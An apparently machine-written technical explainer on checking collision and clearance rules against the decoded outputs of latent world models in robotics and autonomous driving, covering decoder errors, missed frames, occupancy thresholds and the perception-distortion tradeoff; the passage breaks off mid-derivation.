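# Checking safety conditions on the decoded outputs of latent world models

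## What does it mean to check safety on a world model's decoded output?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will unfold given a sequence of actions. Robots, driving systems and game-playing agents use world models to compare possible actions before taking any. Predicting every pixel of a future camera image takes a lot of computation, so world models typically compress each observation into a latent state, a much smaller vector or set of tokens, and predict how that state changes. A planner, the component that chooses actions, then looks for the actions whose predicted future scores best.

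Safety rules concern physical quantities, such as the distance between a robot and a wall or a car's position in its lane. To apply such a rule to a predicted latent state, engineers can decode the state into an image, an occupancy map (a grid that marks which cells of space are filled) or a vector of positions, then test the rule on that decoded output. The rule may be one line of arithmetic, but establishing how much to trust its result is harder, because several learned components stand between the rule and the physical robot.

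### A robot, a post and ten steps

For example, suppose a disc-shaped robot with a radius of 10 cm moves on a flat floor with one obstacle, a round post of the same radius. A ceiling camera captures a 2.56 m by 2.56 m area in images of 64 by 64 pixels, so each pixel is 4 cm wide. The plan has ten actions, each meant to move the robot 20 cm straight ahead. The robot comes closest to the post at step five, when their centres are 25 cm apart. It therefore clears the post by 5 cm, a little more than the width of one pixel.

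| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| x | true state of the world | where robot and post really are |
| o | observation | the ceiling picture |
| E | encoder, turns an observation into a latent state z | compresses the picture |
| f | latent dynamics, gives the next latent state from the present one and an action a | predicts the effect of moving 20 cm |
| D | decoder, turns a latent state into an observation or state vector | draws the predicted picture |
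| h | margin, the signed amount by which the rule holds | distance between the centres minus 20 cm |
| φ | safety predicate, returns "safe" when h is above zero | the discs do not touch or overlap |

Before the robot moves, the camera takes a picture o₀ and the encoder turns it into z₀ = E(o₀). The latent dynamics produces ten predicted latent states, marked with hats: ẑ₁ = f(z₀, a₀), ẑ₂ = f(ẑ₁, a₁), and so on to ẑ₁₀. This sequence, the latent rollout, uses no new camera pictures. The decoder turns each predicted state into a picture, ôₖ = D(ẑₖ). The check locates the robot and post in each decoded picture, computes the margin, and returns "safe" if all ten margins are above zero.

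*Zero-shot Safety Prediction for Autonomous Robots with Foundation World Models* (Mao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same components. It defines safety prediction as determining, from a short record of observations and actions, whether φ(x) will hold at each of several future moments, where x is the true state. A check on decoded output applies φ to ô instead of x, and most of the method's difficulties come from that substitution.

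In real systems, unlike in the example, encoders often take several past pictures, and one latent step may cover several actions. The released navigation and manipulation models examined in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) predict one latent state for every block of five actions. With such a model, the robot's plan would yield two decoded pictures, after steps five and ten, and none for the moments between.

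### Encoded and predicted latents

Suppose the robot carries out its first five actions and the camera takes a new picture, o₅. The encoder turns it into an encoded latent, z₅ = E(o₅). Before the robot moved, the model had already produced a predicted latent, ẑ₅, for the same moment. Training pushes predicted and encoded latents together. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model from raw pixels, and its prediction loss is the squared distance between the predicted latent and the encoded latent of the next frame. Each prediction in that loss starts from encoded latents, whereas a planner feeds predictions back into the model, so errors accumulate over the ten steps.

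Developers normally train the decoder on encoded latents, for which the matching picture is at hand. The loss that Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, used is typical:

‖D(zₜ) − oₜ‖², with zₜ = E(oₜ).

The decoder's training loss does not include the latent dynamics f. When Zhou and colleagues let this loss adjust the dynamics too, planning got worse. A sharp reconstruction of a real picture, D(E(o)), is evidence about the encoder and the decoder, but a safety check depends on D(ẑ₁), …, D(ẑ₁₀), whose inputs come from f, which played no part in the decoder's training.

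Some models narrow this gap. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder to a game-playing model and trained it on the encoded latent and on the latents predicted up to five steps ahead. In three Atari games, the decoded pictures still followed the true ones at five steps but degraded markedly after that. In the board games Go and Gomoku, they degraded less. If the robot's model behaved like the Atari ones, the pictures decoded from the second half of its plan would be degraded.

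### Three families of model

In the first family, reconstruction is part of training. The best-known line is Dreamer, and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version. That version's decoder reconstructs the input from the encoded latent and a running memory, and the reconstruction loss forces the latent state to keep information about the picture. A second loss pulls the predicted distribution of latents towards the encoded one, but switches off once their difference falls below a fixed threshold. Dreamer trains a policy on imagined latent trajectories instead of searching over plans when it acts, and this training makes the policy a planner for our purposes. The policy learns from the latent states, so the decoded pictures are a by-product.

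Models of the second family plan without a decoder. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, predicts the reward, the value of a position and the move to play. Its training does not require the hidden state to match the true state of the environment or to hold enough information to reconstruct the observation. TD-MPC2, a control system by Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), likewise predicts rewards and values from latent rollouts. Joint-embedding models such as DINO-WM and LeWorldModel predict the next latent state and search for actions that bring the last predicted latent close to the latent of a goal picture. Getting pictures from such a model requires fitting a decoder separately. When Maes and colleagues did so, the decoded rollouts kept the global layout of the scene but lost finer details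 such as the angle of the robot's gripper.

The information a latent state leaves out depends on the model's training objective. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, distinguishes states that are sufficient for a task from states that are sufficient for safety, because two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. If a model is trained only to predict the reward for reaching the far wall, training encourages it to represent the post only if hitting the post changes the reward.

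The third family consists of video diffusion models. A diffusion model generates data by removing noise step by step, and *Flow Equivariant World Models* (2026) describes diffusion transformers as the most prominent choice for video world models. The transformer usually works on the latents of a separate autoencoder, an encoder and decoder pair that developers train first and then freeze. In *ACWM-Phys* (2026), the autoencoder shrinks video eightfold along each side of the picture and fourfold in time, with 16 numbers at each remaining position. Applied to the robot's pictures, that compression would leave a grid of 8 by 8 positions, each covering 32 cm of floor. The robot is 20 cm wide and has 5 cm of clearance. The grid is too coarse to represent that clearance, so the numbers at a position would have to encode it.

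The families overlap. Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) trains an autoencoder by reconstruction, freezes it, and then trains a transformer to denoise its latents, much as a video diffusion model does. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) calls this two-stage recipe increasingly common. For a safety check, how the decoder was trained, and on which latents, matters more than the model's family.

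### Why anyone decodes

A latent coordinate has no physical unit. LeWorldModel, for example, is trained with two losses: one pulls predicted latents towards encoded ones, and the other pulls the latents towards a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction. If one rotates the whole latent space and adjusts the encoder and dynamics to match, neither loss changes. So the training doesn't tie any of the 192 latent coordinates to an axis of the room, and a latent distance of 0.3 does not correspond to a fixed number of centimetres. As Mao and colleagues point out, one therefore cannot tell directly from a standard latent state whether a situation is safe, and needs an additional classifier trained on labelled examples.

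The latents may well contain the positions. Maes and colleagues trained small networks to predict physical quantities from the latents in a block-pushing task, and their nonlinear version recovered the pushing agent's location with a correlation of 0.998. Such a network is called a readout or probe, and it is the main alternative to decoding. Decoding to a picture or position vector has the advantage of keeping the safety rule explicit, and people can also look at the picture. A safety engineer who knows the robot but not the network can write the rule, and can raise the required clearance from zero to 10 cm without retraining anything.

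The weakness of this check is that the quantities decoders learn to reproduce are poor guides to the quantities safety rules depend on. Mao and colleagues object that averaged pixel error does not single out small but critical differences, such as a shift of a few pixels that puts a car into a collision. In the example, the post fills about 20 of the 4,096 pixels, so a decoder could omit it and still get 99.5% of the picture right. If the decoder draws the robot two pixels too close to the post, the margin changes from plus 5 cm to minus 3 cm.

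### Three claims in one verdict

People can read three different claims into the word "safe":

1. **The output claim.** The decoded output satisfies the rule: h(D(ẑₖ)) > 0 for every step k from 1 to 10.
2. **The rollout claim.** The latent rollout that the planner scored represents a safe future.
3. **The world claim.** The real system will be safe: if the robot carries out the ten actions, h(xₖ) > 0 at every step.

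The check computes the first claim directly. Provided that it finds robot and post correctly in the drawn pictures, there is little to dispute.

The rollout claim needs a definition of "represents". A workable one is that ẑₖ represents every true state whose image the encoder would map to ẑₖ or very near it, so the claim holds only if the margin is positive in all of those states. Suppose a hanging lamp hides the post from the camera. The latent state is then consistent with a floor with a post and a floor without one, and the rollout claim fails, yet the decoder still outputs a single image, perhaps of an empty floor. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, call this an estimation gap, in which the current observations do not reveal the safety-critical quantity, such as temperature in a cooking task. They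 distinguish it from a prediction gap, in which a failure is visible once it happens but cannot be reliably predicted from the available observations.

Even when the camera sees everything, decoder errors can make the output claim disagree with the other two. Hansen and Wang describe how a model shown an unfamiliar maze may reconstruct the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a different maze from its training data. A check on that picture would measure clearance from the wrong walls. The planner usually scores latents without using the picture.

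How closely a rollout matches what happens in the world depends on the accuracy of the latent dynamics. Tian and colleagues tested a planner on a task where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, executing its plans in a simulator after each round of search. The share of plans that reached the goal peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the model's predicted cost for them kept falling. The experiment shows that a predicted future can improve by the planner's measure while the real outcome gets worse, but it measured success at reaching a goal, and collisions may follow a different pattern.

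### False safe verdicts and false alarms

A check can err in two ways when measured against the world claim. It can pass a plan that in reality violates the rule (a false safe verdict), or it can reject a plan that would have been fine (a false alarm), for instance because the decoder drew a smudge in the robot's path. Mao and colleagues count "safe" as the positive result, so the dangerous error, a false safe verdict, is a false positive in their work. In papers that count detecting a hazard as the positive result, the same error is a false negative.

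Overall accuracy hides the difference. Imagine 1,000 plans for the robot, of which 50 would hit the post:

| | 50 plans that collide | 950 plans that stay clear |
|---|---|---|
| Check returns "safe" | 10 (false safe verdicts) | 855 |
| Check returns "unsafe" | 40 | 95 (false alarms) |

This check is right in 89.5% of cases. A check that always returned "safe" would be right in 95% but would catch no collisions. The most important figure for safety is the false safe rate, which is 20% because the check missed 10 of the 50 collisions.

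Over a ten-step plan, the check raises a false alarm if any of the ten pictures shows a spurious object in the robot's path. It gives a false safe verdict only if it misses the violation at every step where one occurs. If the robot clips the post only at step five, the check has to miss it in just that one picture.

Engineers can trade one error for the other by requiring more clearance. With a required margin of 10 cm, the check tolerates a drawing error of two pixels, but it also rejects the robot's original plan, which clears the post by 5 cm. Kim and colleagues found a similar tradeoff on hardware. Their remedies, tested both with thermal and touch sensors and with a camera alone, made a robot arm safer but more conservative at cooking tasks.

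## How is a check on decoded output built?

A collision check measures the gap between the robot's footprint and the region it must stay out of, so it needs both shapes in the same coordinates. Designs measure the gap in much the same way and differ mainly in whether they get the shapes by decoding a picture, a map of occupied cells, or a vector of positions.

### Signed clearance along a path

Let d(p) be the signed distance from a point p to the nearest obstacle surface, positive outside the obstacle and negative inside it. If the robot's body covers the points B(x) when it is in state x, its signed clearance is the smallest distance over the whole body:

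h(x) = min d(p), over all p in B(x).

For the disc-shaped robot and the post, this gives the distance between the centres minus 20 cm, as before. For a whole plan lasting T seconds, the check needs the minimum over time as well:

h_path = min h(x(t)), over all t from 0 to T.

If the obstacles stand still, h_path is positive exactly when the swept footprint, the whole area the body passes over, touches none of them. If they move, the check has to compare the body's footprint at each moment with the obstacles' positions at that moment, since a car can safely drive over a spot that another car left two seconds ago.

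A decoder produces output only at certain times t₁, …, t_K, so in practice the check computes

h_frames = min h(x(t_k)), over k from 1 to K.

This is a minimum over fewer moments, so it can never be smaller than h_path. Any error from skipping moments therefore makes the plan look safer than it is.

### A wall between two frames

Suppose the robot drives at 2 m/s towards a wall that is 0.1 m thick and starts 1.20 m from the robot's starting point. The model predicts a frame every 0.25 s, so the robot moves 0.5 m between frames.

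| Time | Robot covers | Clearance | Decoded frame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 s | 0.90 m to 1.10 m | +10 cm | yes |
| 0.625 s | 1.15 m to 1.35 m | −5 cm | no |
| 0.750 s | 1.40 m to 1.60 m | +10 cm | yes |

The first frame shows the robot 10 cm short of the wall, and the second shows it 10 cm past the wall. The robot overlaps the wall for 0.3 m of travel (its own width plus the wall's thickness) and moves 0.5 m between frames, so if the starting point is random, 40% of such crossings fall entirely between frames. Programmers of physics simulators call this tunnelling. It happens because the frames are too far apart, so even a perfect decoder would not fix it.

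A real robot would hit the wall and stop, and an accurate world model would show it stopped there in the next frame. The check can use this only if it takes the robot's position from the decoded frame. Many checks instead take it from the planned path, which continues through the wall.

Engineers can close the gap by predicting more frames. Here, one frame every 0.15 s would always catch the overlap. They can also test the whole area swept between two frames, which requires an assumption about how the robot moves in between, usually in a straight line. A third remedy uses a speed limit. If no point of the robot approaches an obstacle faster than v, clearance cannot fall faster than v either, so between two frames Δt apart it stays above

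(h_k + h_{k+1} − vΔt) / 2.

In the example, this is (10 + 10 − 50)/2 = −15 cm, so the check can't rule out a collision and should reject the plan. This also causes more false alarms: a robot that stays 20 cm from the wall as it drives would fail too, because 20 + 20 is less than 50.

### Checking a decoded picture

To check a decoded picture, a detector or segmentation network first finds the relevant objects in it. The check then converts their pixels into metres and tests for overlap. With a ceiling camera over a flat floor, the conversion is a fixed scale, 4 cm per pixel in the example. With a forward-facing camera it also depends on depth. An object that appears u pixels to the right of the picture's centre, at depth Z, is

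X = uZ / f

to the right of the camera, where f is the focal length in pixels. Take f = 500 and a pedestrian 50 pixels right of centre. At a depth of 7 m the pedestrian is 0.7 m to the side, and a car that extends 0.9 m to each side of its camera will hit them. If the depth estimate is 10 m, the computed offset is 1.0 m and the check passes. The estimate usually comes from another learned network, including in guards that run on generated video.

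*Driving into the Future* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) describes Drive-WM, an early driving system of this kind. A planner trained on human driving proposes one trajectory for each of the commands "go straight", "turn left" and "turn right". For each trajectory, a video diffusion model generates what the car's six cameras would see. An object detector and a road-map predictor then run on the generated frames. Hand-written formulas turn their outputs into an object reward, which grows with the distance to other road users, and a map reward for keeping away from the curb and near the centre line. The system multiplies the two rewards and picks the trajectory with the highest product. It sets no minimum score, so it picks a trajectory even if all three predicted futures end in a collision.

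On recorded drives from nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving, the chosen trajectories collided with another road user in 0.26% of cases on average, compared with 0.93% when the command was picked at random and 0.22% when the correct command was taken from the recording. The check avoided most of the extra collisions that random commands caused, but using the correct command still led to slightly fewer. The test was open-loop, meaning that the evaluators compared planned paths with recorded traffic, which could not react to the car.

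The detector is a weak point. When Wang and colleagues told the generator where to draw every object, the detector's average precision (a score out of 100 for finding objects in the right places) was 20.7 on the generated frames, compared with 37.8 on real ones. Part of that gap comes from objects the generator drew badly and part from objects the detector missed, and both make a safety check less reliable.

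A successor from November 2026 keeps the idea of one generated video per candidate trajectory but scores the videos differently. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), the reward is

R = S × (w_T·TTC + w_P·P + w_C·C) / (w_T + w_P + w_C).

Every term lies between 0 and 1. P stands for progress, C for comfort, and TTC for how long the car keeps a safe clearance. S is a safety gate that drops when the generated video contains a collision, and drops further the earlier the collision comes. With equal weights, a cautious trajectory with S = 1, clearance and comfort of 1, and progress of only 0.3 scores 0.77. A trajectory with S = 0.1 can't score above 0.1, however fast and comfortable it is. The researchers trained the generator on accident videos as well as ordinary driving, because a model trained only on safe outcomes tends to generate safe outcomes. In 200 test scenes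 where only one of two candidate trajectories succeeds, it picked the successful one more reliably than Vista, an earlier driving world model.

Other recent systems do not score predicted frames in this way. *UniDrive-WM* (2026) feeds its predicted frames back into the planner as an additional input. *TrajWAM* (2026) lists several models, including Fast-WAM and SimWAM, that learn from future prediction during training but skip it while driving, so a run-time check has no decoded future to evaluate.

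### Checking a decoded map

A check on an occupancy map needs no depth step, because each cell already has a position in metres. The decoder outputs a probability for every cell at every future step. The check places the vehicle's footprint at each planned pose, looks up the cells underneath, and reports a violation if any of them counts as occupied.

*Driving in the Occupancy World* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) introduces Drive-OccWorld, which forecasts occupancy in 0.2 m cells for about 50 m in every direction around the car. Its planner adds up three penalties for each candidate trajectory. The first is for overlapping or coming close to cells that other road users occupy, the second is for leaving the road, and the third is learned by a small network. Under the same evaluation protocol, Drive-OccWorld's average collision rate was 0.11%, compared with 0.26% for Drive-WM.

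After the cost function has selected a trajectory, however, another learned module adjusts it. When Yang and colleagues removed this refinement in a test with a shorter horizon, the collision rate rose from 0.09% to 0.20%. But with the refinement, the path the car would drive differs from the one the explicit rule scored.

It is hard to choose the probability threshold above which a cell counts as occupied. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 to a pedestrian being ahead in two seconds, but splits it evenly among four neighbouring cells, so each gets 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 marks all four cells as free and the pedestrian disappears from the map, while a threshold of 0.2 marks all four as occupied and the check treats the pedestrian as four cells wide.

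*RiskWorld* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) takes the highest occupancy value under the car's footprint, so it needs no cut-off for individual cells. In the pedestrian example, this gives 0.25 whether the car covers one of the four cells or all of them, although the chance of a collision is 25% in the first case and 100% in the second. RiskWorld then checks the same footprint on a map in which everything stays where it is now. If the forecast shows more occupancy than this frozen map, a learned correction can raise the trajectory's collision score but never lower it. RiskWorld applies thresholds to that score to determine whether to consider switching to another trajectory.

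RiskWorld computes one forecast and uses it for all 12 of its candidate trajectories, whereas Drive-WM generates a separate future for each. Sharing one forecast takes much less computation, but the forecast can't show another driver braking because the car cut in. RiskWorld was also tested with human-annotated present and past positions of other road users, an advantage that a real car lacks.

A check that runs only at the forecast's time steps can miss collisions between them. RiskWorld's forecast advances in steps of 0.5 s, and the nuScenes annotations used to train many occupancy models have the same spacing. A car moving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) travels 7.5 m in each step. If the car is 4.5 m long, it overlaps a standing pedestrian 0.5 m deep for only 5 m of that travel, so the check would miss a third of such collisions.

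**Footprints.** Yu, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReferee*, give the most explicit version of the rule. Their model generates future video, but the check does not use it. A separate network predicts a drivable-area map and a series of vehicle-occupancy maps from the camera frames already seen. The check simulates how the car would follow the plan, places five points on it at each pose (the four corners and the centre), and computes two numbers for each hazard:

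- n, the number of poses at which any of the five points lies in an unsafe cell
- m, the smallest distance from any of the points to an unsafe cell, over all poses

The distance is unsigned and is zero everywhere inside an unsafe cell, so m is the same for a scrape and a head-on crash. The system therefore ranks candidate plans by n first and uses m only to break ties. If the default plan has a violation or comes within 0.4 metres of a hazard, the model samples a second plan and the check compares the two.

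Yu and colleagues tested the simplified geometry on scenes in which the base policy had failed. Even with the true map, the rule missed 21% of the collision failures and 37% of the drivable-area failures that the benchmark's official evaluator found. They attribute part of this to the coarser representation, which uses five points and 0.4 m cells. Replacing the true map with the predicted one changed the clearance from the road edge by 0.50 m on average, which is more than the alarm threshold. They therefore use the margins to compare plans on the same map, not as safety certificates. In 12,146 test scenes, switching plans repaired a safety failure in 53 and introduced one in 9. A learned verifier that received the same map did no better.

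Forecast maps are still inaccurate. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of cells occupied in both the forecast and reality divided by the number occupied in either. *MemAnchorWorld* (November 2026) reports an average IoU of 22.84%, the best of the models it compares. If the forecast and reality have the same number of occupied cells, about 37% of those cells coincide. IoU heavily penalizes small errors on thin surfaces, since a wall one cell thick scores zero if the model places it one cell too far away. But an error of that size can change the result of a check that allows one cell of clearance.

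### Checking a decoded state vector

If the decoder outputs numbers such as positions, angles and speeds, the rule can be a single inequality. It can also include quantities that one picture doesn't show. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² needs v²/4 metres to stop, so a sensible rule is

gap − v²/4 > 0.

At 2 m/s the robot needs 1 m to stop. If the gap is 0.8 m, a rule that checks only positions would return "safe" even though the robot can no longer stop in time. Estimating the speed from two decoded pictures would magnify small errors. If the pictures are 0.25 s apart, an error of one pixel, or 4 cm, changes the estimated speed by 0.16 m/s.

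Mao and colleagues make the latent state itself readable. Each coordinate of their physically interpretable latent stands for a physical quantity, so the safety rule can be applied without a decoder. Their system passes each observed picture to Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, and keeps only the centre point of each object. A language model (GPT-3.5 or Gemma) receives the recent centre points and actions as text and predicts the next centre points. In cart-pole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the rule requires the pole to stay within 45 degrees of vertical. In lunar lander, a simulated landing task, the craft must stay between horizontal positions 8 and 12 on a scale of 20.

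Mao and colleagues reverse the usual order by detecting objects in real images before making predictions. Drive-WM predicts an image and then detects objects in it, so its detector has to work on generated images.

Their results show that how useful a readable state is depends on how accurately it is predicted. In lunar lander, the conventional world model with a learned safety classifier returned "safe" every time, a false safe rate of 100%. The GPT-3.5 version, given eight past steps, had a false safe rate below 1% at every horizon, but it raised many false alarms at some horizons. In cart-pole, the language models missed 90% to 100% of failures at 30 steps ahead, while a small network trained on 30,000 sequences to predict the same centre points missed 8%. The rule was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the prediction.

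Centre points also leave out an object's size, which a clearance rule needs. To save computation, the system discards any object that has not moved in the observed pictures. This is harmless in these two tasks, but in the robot example it would discard the post.

Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, combine a state vector with a map. JEPA-Shield plans parking manoeuvres for a car, or a tractor with a trailer, seen from above. It uses a frozen LeWorldModel, the small joint-embedding model described earlier, and adds two networks:

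1. A motion predictor turns each latent rollout into future positions and headings relative to the present.
2. A mask decoder turns the current picture's features into a map of unsafe pixels, with a threshold of 0.5.

The system then uses hand-written constraints to check every predicted pose against the mask, the edge of the workspace and, for the trailer, the angle at which it would jackknife. It also widens each predicted pose by an error bound estimated on held-out data, and keeps only plans that it can finish by braking to a safe stop.

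JEPA-Shield decodes the mask once per planning cycle and uses it for all candidates. For the tractor-trailer, it samples 640 action sequences of 24 steps in each of six rounds, so decoding a separate mask for every step would take 92,160 decodings instead of one. Because the mask comes from a real picture, the decoder is also never applied to predicted latents, which an ordinary image decoder has not seen in training. However, using one mask assumes that every obstacle stays where it is. The plans reach 4.8 to 6.4 s ahead, long enough for a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s to cover 7 to 9 m. The system takes a new picture and decodes a new mask every 0.2 s, so it can respond to a moving obstacle but not anticipate its movement.

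In 288 simulated parking trials, Kim and colleagues observed no collisions or other violations. When they switched the shield off, 34.4% of the tractor-trailer trials became unsafe. The obstacles were parked vehicles, so these trials did not test the assumption. The check also covers only moments 0.2 s apart, and a vehicle at the top speed of 1.5 m/s moves 30 cm between them. A car could not pass all the way through an obstacle in that distance, but one of its corners could clip an obstacle between checks.

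### What each design learns and which labels it needs

| Design | Learned | Hand-written | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive-WM, Wang and colleagues | trajectory planner, video generator, object detector, map predictor | distance rewards and their product | 3D boxes, road maps, recorded trajectories |
| Neutral world model, *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* | trajectory policies, video generator | reward formula with safety gate | boxes around road users, the car's own path, accident clips |
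| Drive-OccWorld, Yang and colleagues | occupancy forecast, one cost term, final refinement | costs for road users and road edge | class and motion of each occupied cell, recorded trajectories |
| RiskWorld, Zeng and colleagues | occupancy forecast, collision scores and their correction | footprint lookup, rule for switching plans | future occupancy, recorded trajectories; road users' positions and road map also at run time |
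| DriveReferee, Yu and colleagues | driving policy, map predictor | vehicle dynamics, overlap and clearance tests | maps of drivable area and vehicles |
| Object centres, Mao and colleagues | nothing for the task; general segmentation and language models | angle and position limits, filter for still objects | none |
| JEPA-Shield, Kim and colleagues | world model, motion predictor, mask decoder | constraints, braking manoeuvre | true vehicle states and unsafe areas from a simulator |

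The labels affect the results as well as the cost. *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists average collision rates for several versions of OccWorld, an earlier occupancy model. The rate was 2.02% for the camera version without additional labels and 0.70% for the version that also learned from labelled laser scans.

Labels also limit which hazards a rule can cover, because a detector finds only the kinds of object it has learned. Wang and colleagues note that a damaged road surface or water spraying from a sprinkler is hard to express as boxes or map lines. They tried showing generated videos to GPT-4V, a general vision-language model, and having it grade the driving options, for instance with a puddle ahead. That covers more hazards, but the verdict comes from another learned model instead of a rule that an engineer can read.

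## Why do reconstructions lose objects or invent them?

A collision check can measure the distance to an obstacle only if the decoder has drawn it. Decoders sometimes leave obstacles out, draw them faintly in several places, or draw obstacles that do not exist. Part of the cause is the training objective, so some of these errors would remain even if training worked perfectly.

### The average of two possible pictures

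Most decoders learn by minimizing the squared difference between the decoded picture and the real one. Several real pictures o may be compatible with the same latent state z. Let m be their average, weighted by how likely each picture is. Whatever picture g the decoder draws, its expected error is

E[‖g − o‖² | z] = ‖g − m‖² + E[‖o − m‖² | z].

The last term measures how much the possible pictures differ from one another and doesn't depend on g. The term before it is zero when g = m. A fully trained decoder therefore outputs m, the conditional mean.

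Suppose the ceiling camera from the earlier example looks down on a dark floor (brightness 0) and a bright box (brightness 1) that covers 3 by 3 pixels of the 64 by 64 image. The box blocks either the robot's left path or its right path. Given the latent state, both sides are equally likely, perhaps because the encoder didn't record which side the box is on, or because the box is on a moving cart that could still turn either way.

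The average picture shows two boxes, each half as bright as the real one. All 18 affected pixels are off by 0.5, so the total squared error is 18 × 0.25 = 4.5, or 4.5/4096 per pixel. A check that counts pixels brighter than 0.6 as obstacles finds none and passes both paths. With a threshold of 0.4, it finds two obstacles and rejects both paths. Occupancy maps have a similar problem, but a value of 0.5 in an occupancy map stands for a probability, while a half-bright patch in a picture could also be a grey box that is certainly there.

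Training on absolute error instead of squared error does not help. The picture that minimizes absolute error takes the median value of each pixel. If the box is equally likely to be in any of three places, the pixels in each place are dark two times out of three, so the median picture shows an empty floor.

*Frozen Flows Forget* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of error in ODEWorld, a recent robot world model that predicts how the latent state changes between a start picture and a goal picture. In recorded demonstrations of a robot arm, the original model never moved the object the arm was supposed to carry. After retraining with losses on latents alone, the model did move it. In one example, however, the object was missing from the decoded frames between steps 28 and 40 of 64, while the arm was carrying it, and then reappeared in the basket. A clearance check could not have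 measured the object's distance from obstacles in those frames.

Among the variants Chen, Li and colleagues trained, the one with the lowest pixel error was also the most static. They explain this by the averaging effect, in which a blurry and nearly motionless picture scores best when many next frames are possible. But an ordinary video predictor trained on the same data reproduced the timing of the movement well, so the future in these demonstrations was largely predictable. They attribute the failure to sparse training signals. Each demonstration had up to 275 frames but only about five reference points, all compared only as latents.

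Their remedy was to also train the latent dynamics on errors in the decoded frames. This raised the total predicted motion from 11% to 29% of the real amount in one pair of training runs but lowered it in the other. They measured only predictions, not planning. In DINO-WM, letting the decoder's loss adjust the dynamics had made planning worse.

### Small objects in a pixel loss

If the decoder draws no box, nine pixels are wrong by 1, and the error is 9/4096 per pixel. Making the whole picture 5% too bright would produce a slightly larger error. Training therefore does very little to make a decoder draw the box, which is the one thing the check depends on.

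Researchers often report such errors as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels. For brightness values between 0 and 1, PSNR is −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared error, so higher is better. A picture that is perfect except for the missing box scores 26.6 dB. The decoder that Chen, Li and colleagues used scored 26.7 dB on latents encoded from real frames, and 19 to 20 dB late in predicted rollouts. Even at their best score, a missing obstacle of this size could go unnoticed.

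Video games provided early evidence that decoders lose small objects. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports that the second version of Dreamer, which it introduced, matched or beat four other methods in every game except Video Pinball. The researchers suspected that the reconstruction loss gave too little weight to the ball, which is a single pixel. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) describes a more direct test, in which a trained agent played from reconstructed frames instead of real ones. With a standard variational autoencoder (VAE), a common type of encoder and decoder, the reconstructions mostly left out the ball in Pong. The agent scored much lower than with a model whose loss gave extra weight to the regions that mattered to the agent.

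Whether a model keeps a small object can also depend on the scene and on the model's size. In *Drama* (2024), a small world model often left the ball out of its imagined frames of Breakout but mostly kept it in Pong, and a larger version kept it in most Breakout frames too. Much larger models can still lose small objects. *IntPhys 2* (2025), a benchmark of intuitive physics, reports a case where the video model Cosmos failed to reconstruct a ball properly after a few frames, although the ball was still visible in the input. The researchers suspect that the ball's small size was the cause but call this speculative. The video was also unlike Cosmos's training data and had a much reduced frame rate.

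One remedy is to give important pixels more weight. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) does this for pixels that influence the robot's controller, and deliberately accepts a worse picture elsewhere. This is a drawback for safety checks because the pixels of a hazard that the controller ignores get little weight.

Weighting also leaves the ambiguity in place. Suppose an obstacle covers a pixel with probability p, and errors on obstacle pixels count w times as much as errors on floor pixels. The best brightness for that pixel is then

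pw / (pw + 1 − p).

With p = 0.5 and w = 9, this gives 0.9, so the decoder draws two almost solid boxes. That makes a missed obstacle less likely, but both paths now look blocked.

### Why a sharper decoder does not solve the problem

Developers can also train a decoder to produce sharp pictures, for instance by using a diffusion model or a second network trained to distinguish decoded pictures from real ones. In the example, an ideal sharp decoder draws a single box on a randomly chosen side. The total error is zero if the side is right and 18 if it is wrong, because nine pixels lack the box and nine others show a box that is not there. The average error is 9, twice that of the blurry picture.

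| The decoder draws | Average total squared error | Check on the left path |
|---|---|---|
| two half-bright boxes | 4.5 | passes or fails, depending on the threshold |
| nothing | 9 | always passes |
| one box on a random side | 9 | passes half the time |

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that some exchange of this kind is unavoidable. They studied how to restore an original picture X from a degraded version Y; here, the latent state takes the place of Y. A restoration method produces a picture X̂, and they judge it by two quantities. Its distortion is the average difference between X̂ and X, by some measure Δ. Its perceptual index d(p_X, p_X̂) is the distance between the distribution of real pictures and that of restored ones, so it is zero when nobody could tell the two apart. The best index a method can achieve with distortion of at most D is

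P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D.

The minimum is over every possible way of producing X̂ from Y. Blau and Michaeli proved that P(D) never increases as D grows, and that it is convex if d is convex in its second argument. This holds for any distortion measure, including those that compare a neural network's features instead of pixels. A method already on this curve can become more realistic only by becoming less accurate, and vice versa.

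For squared error, they also proved that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum error. Picking a picture at random, according to how probable each one is given Y, gives exactly twice the minimum. In the example, that is an error of 9 instead of 4.5.

If the two box positions are the only possible pictures, the whole curve is easy to write down. Take d to be the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, and let the decoder draw the blurry picture in a fraction q of cases and a single random box otherwise. Its total error is D = 9 − 4.5q and its index is q. No decoder does better, so

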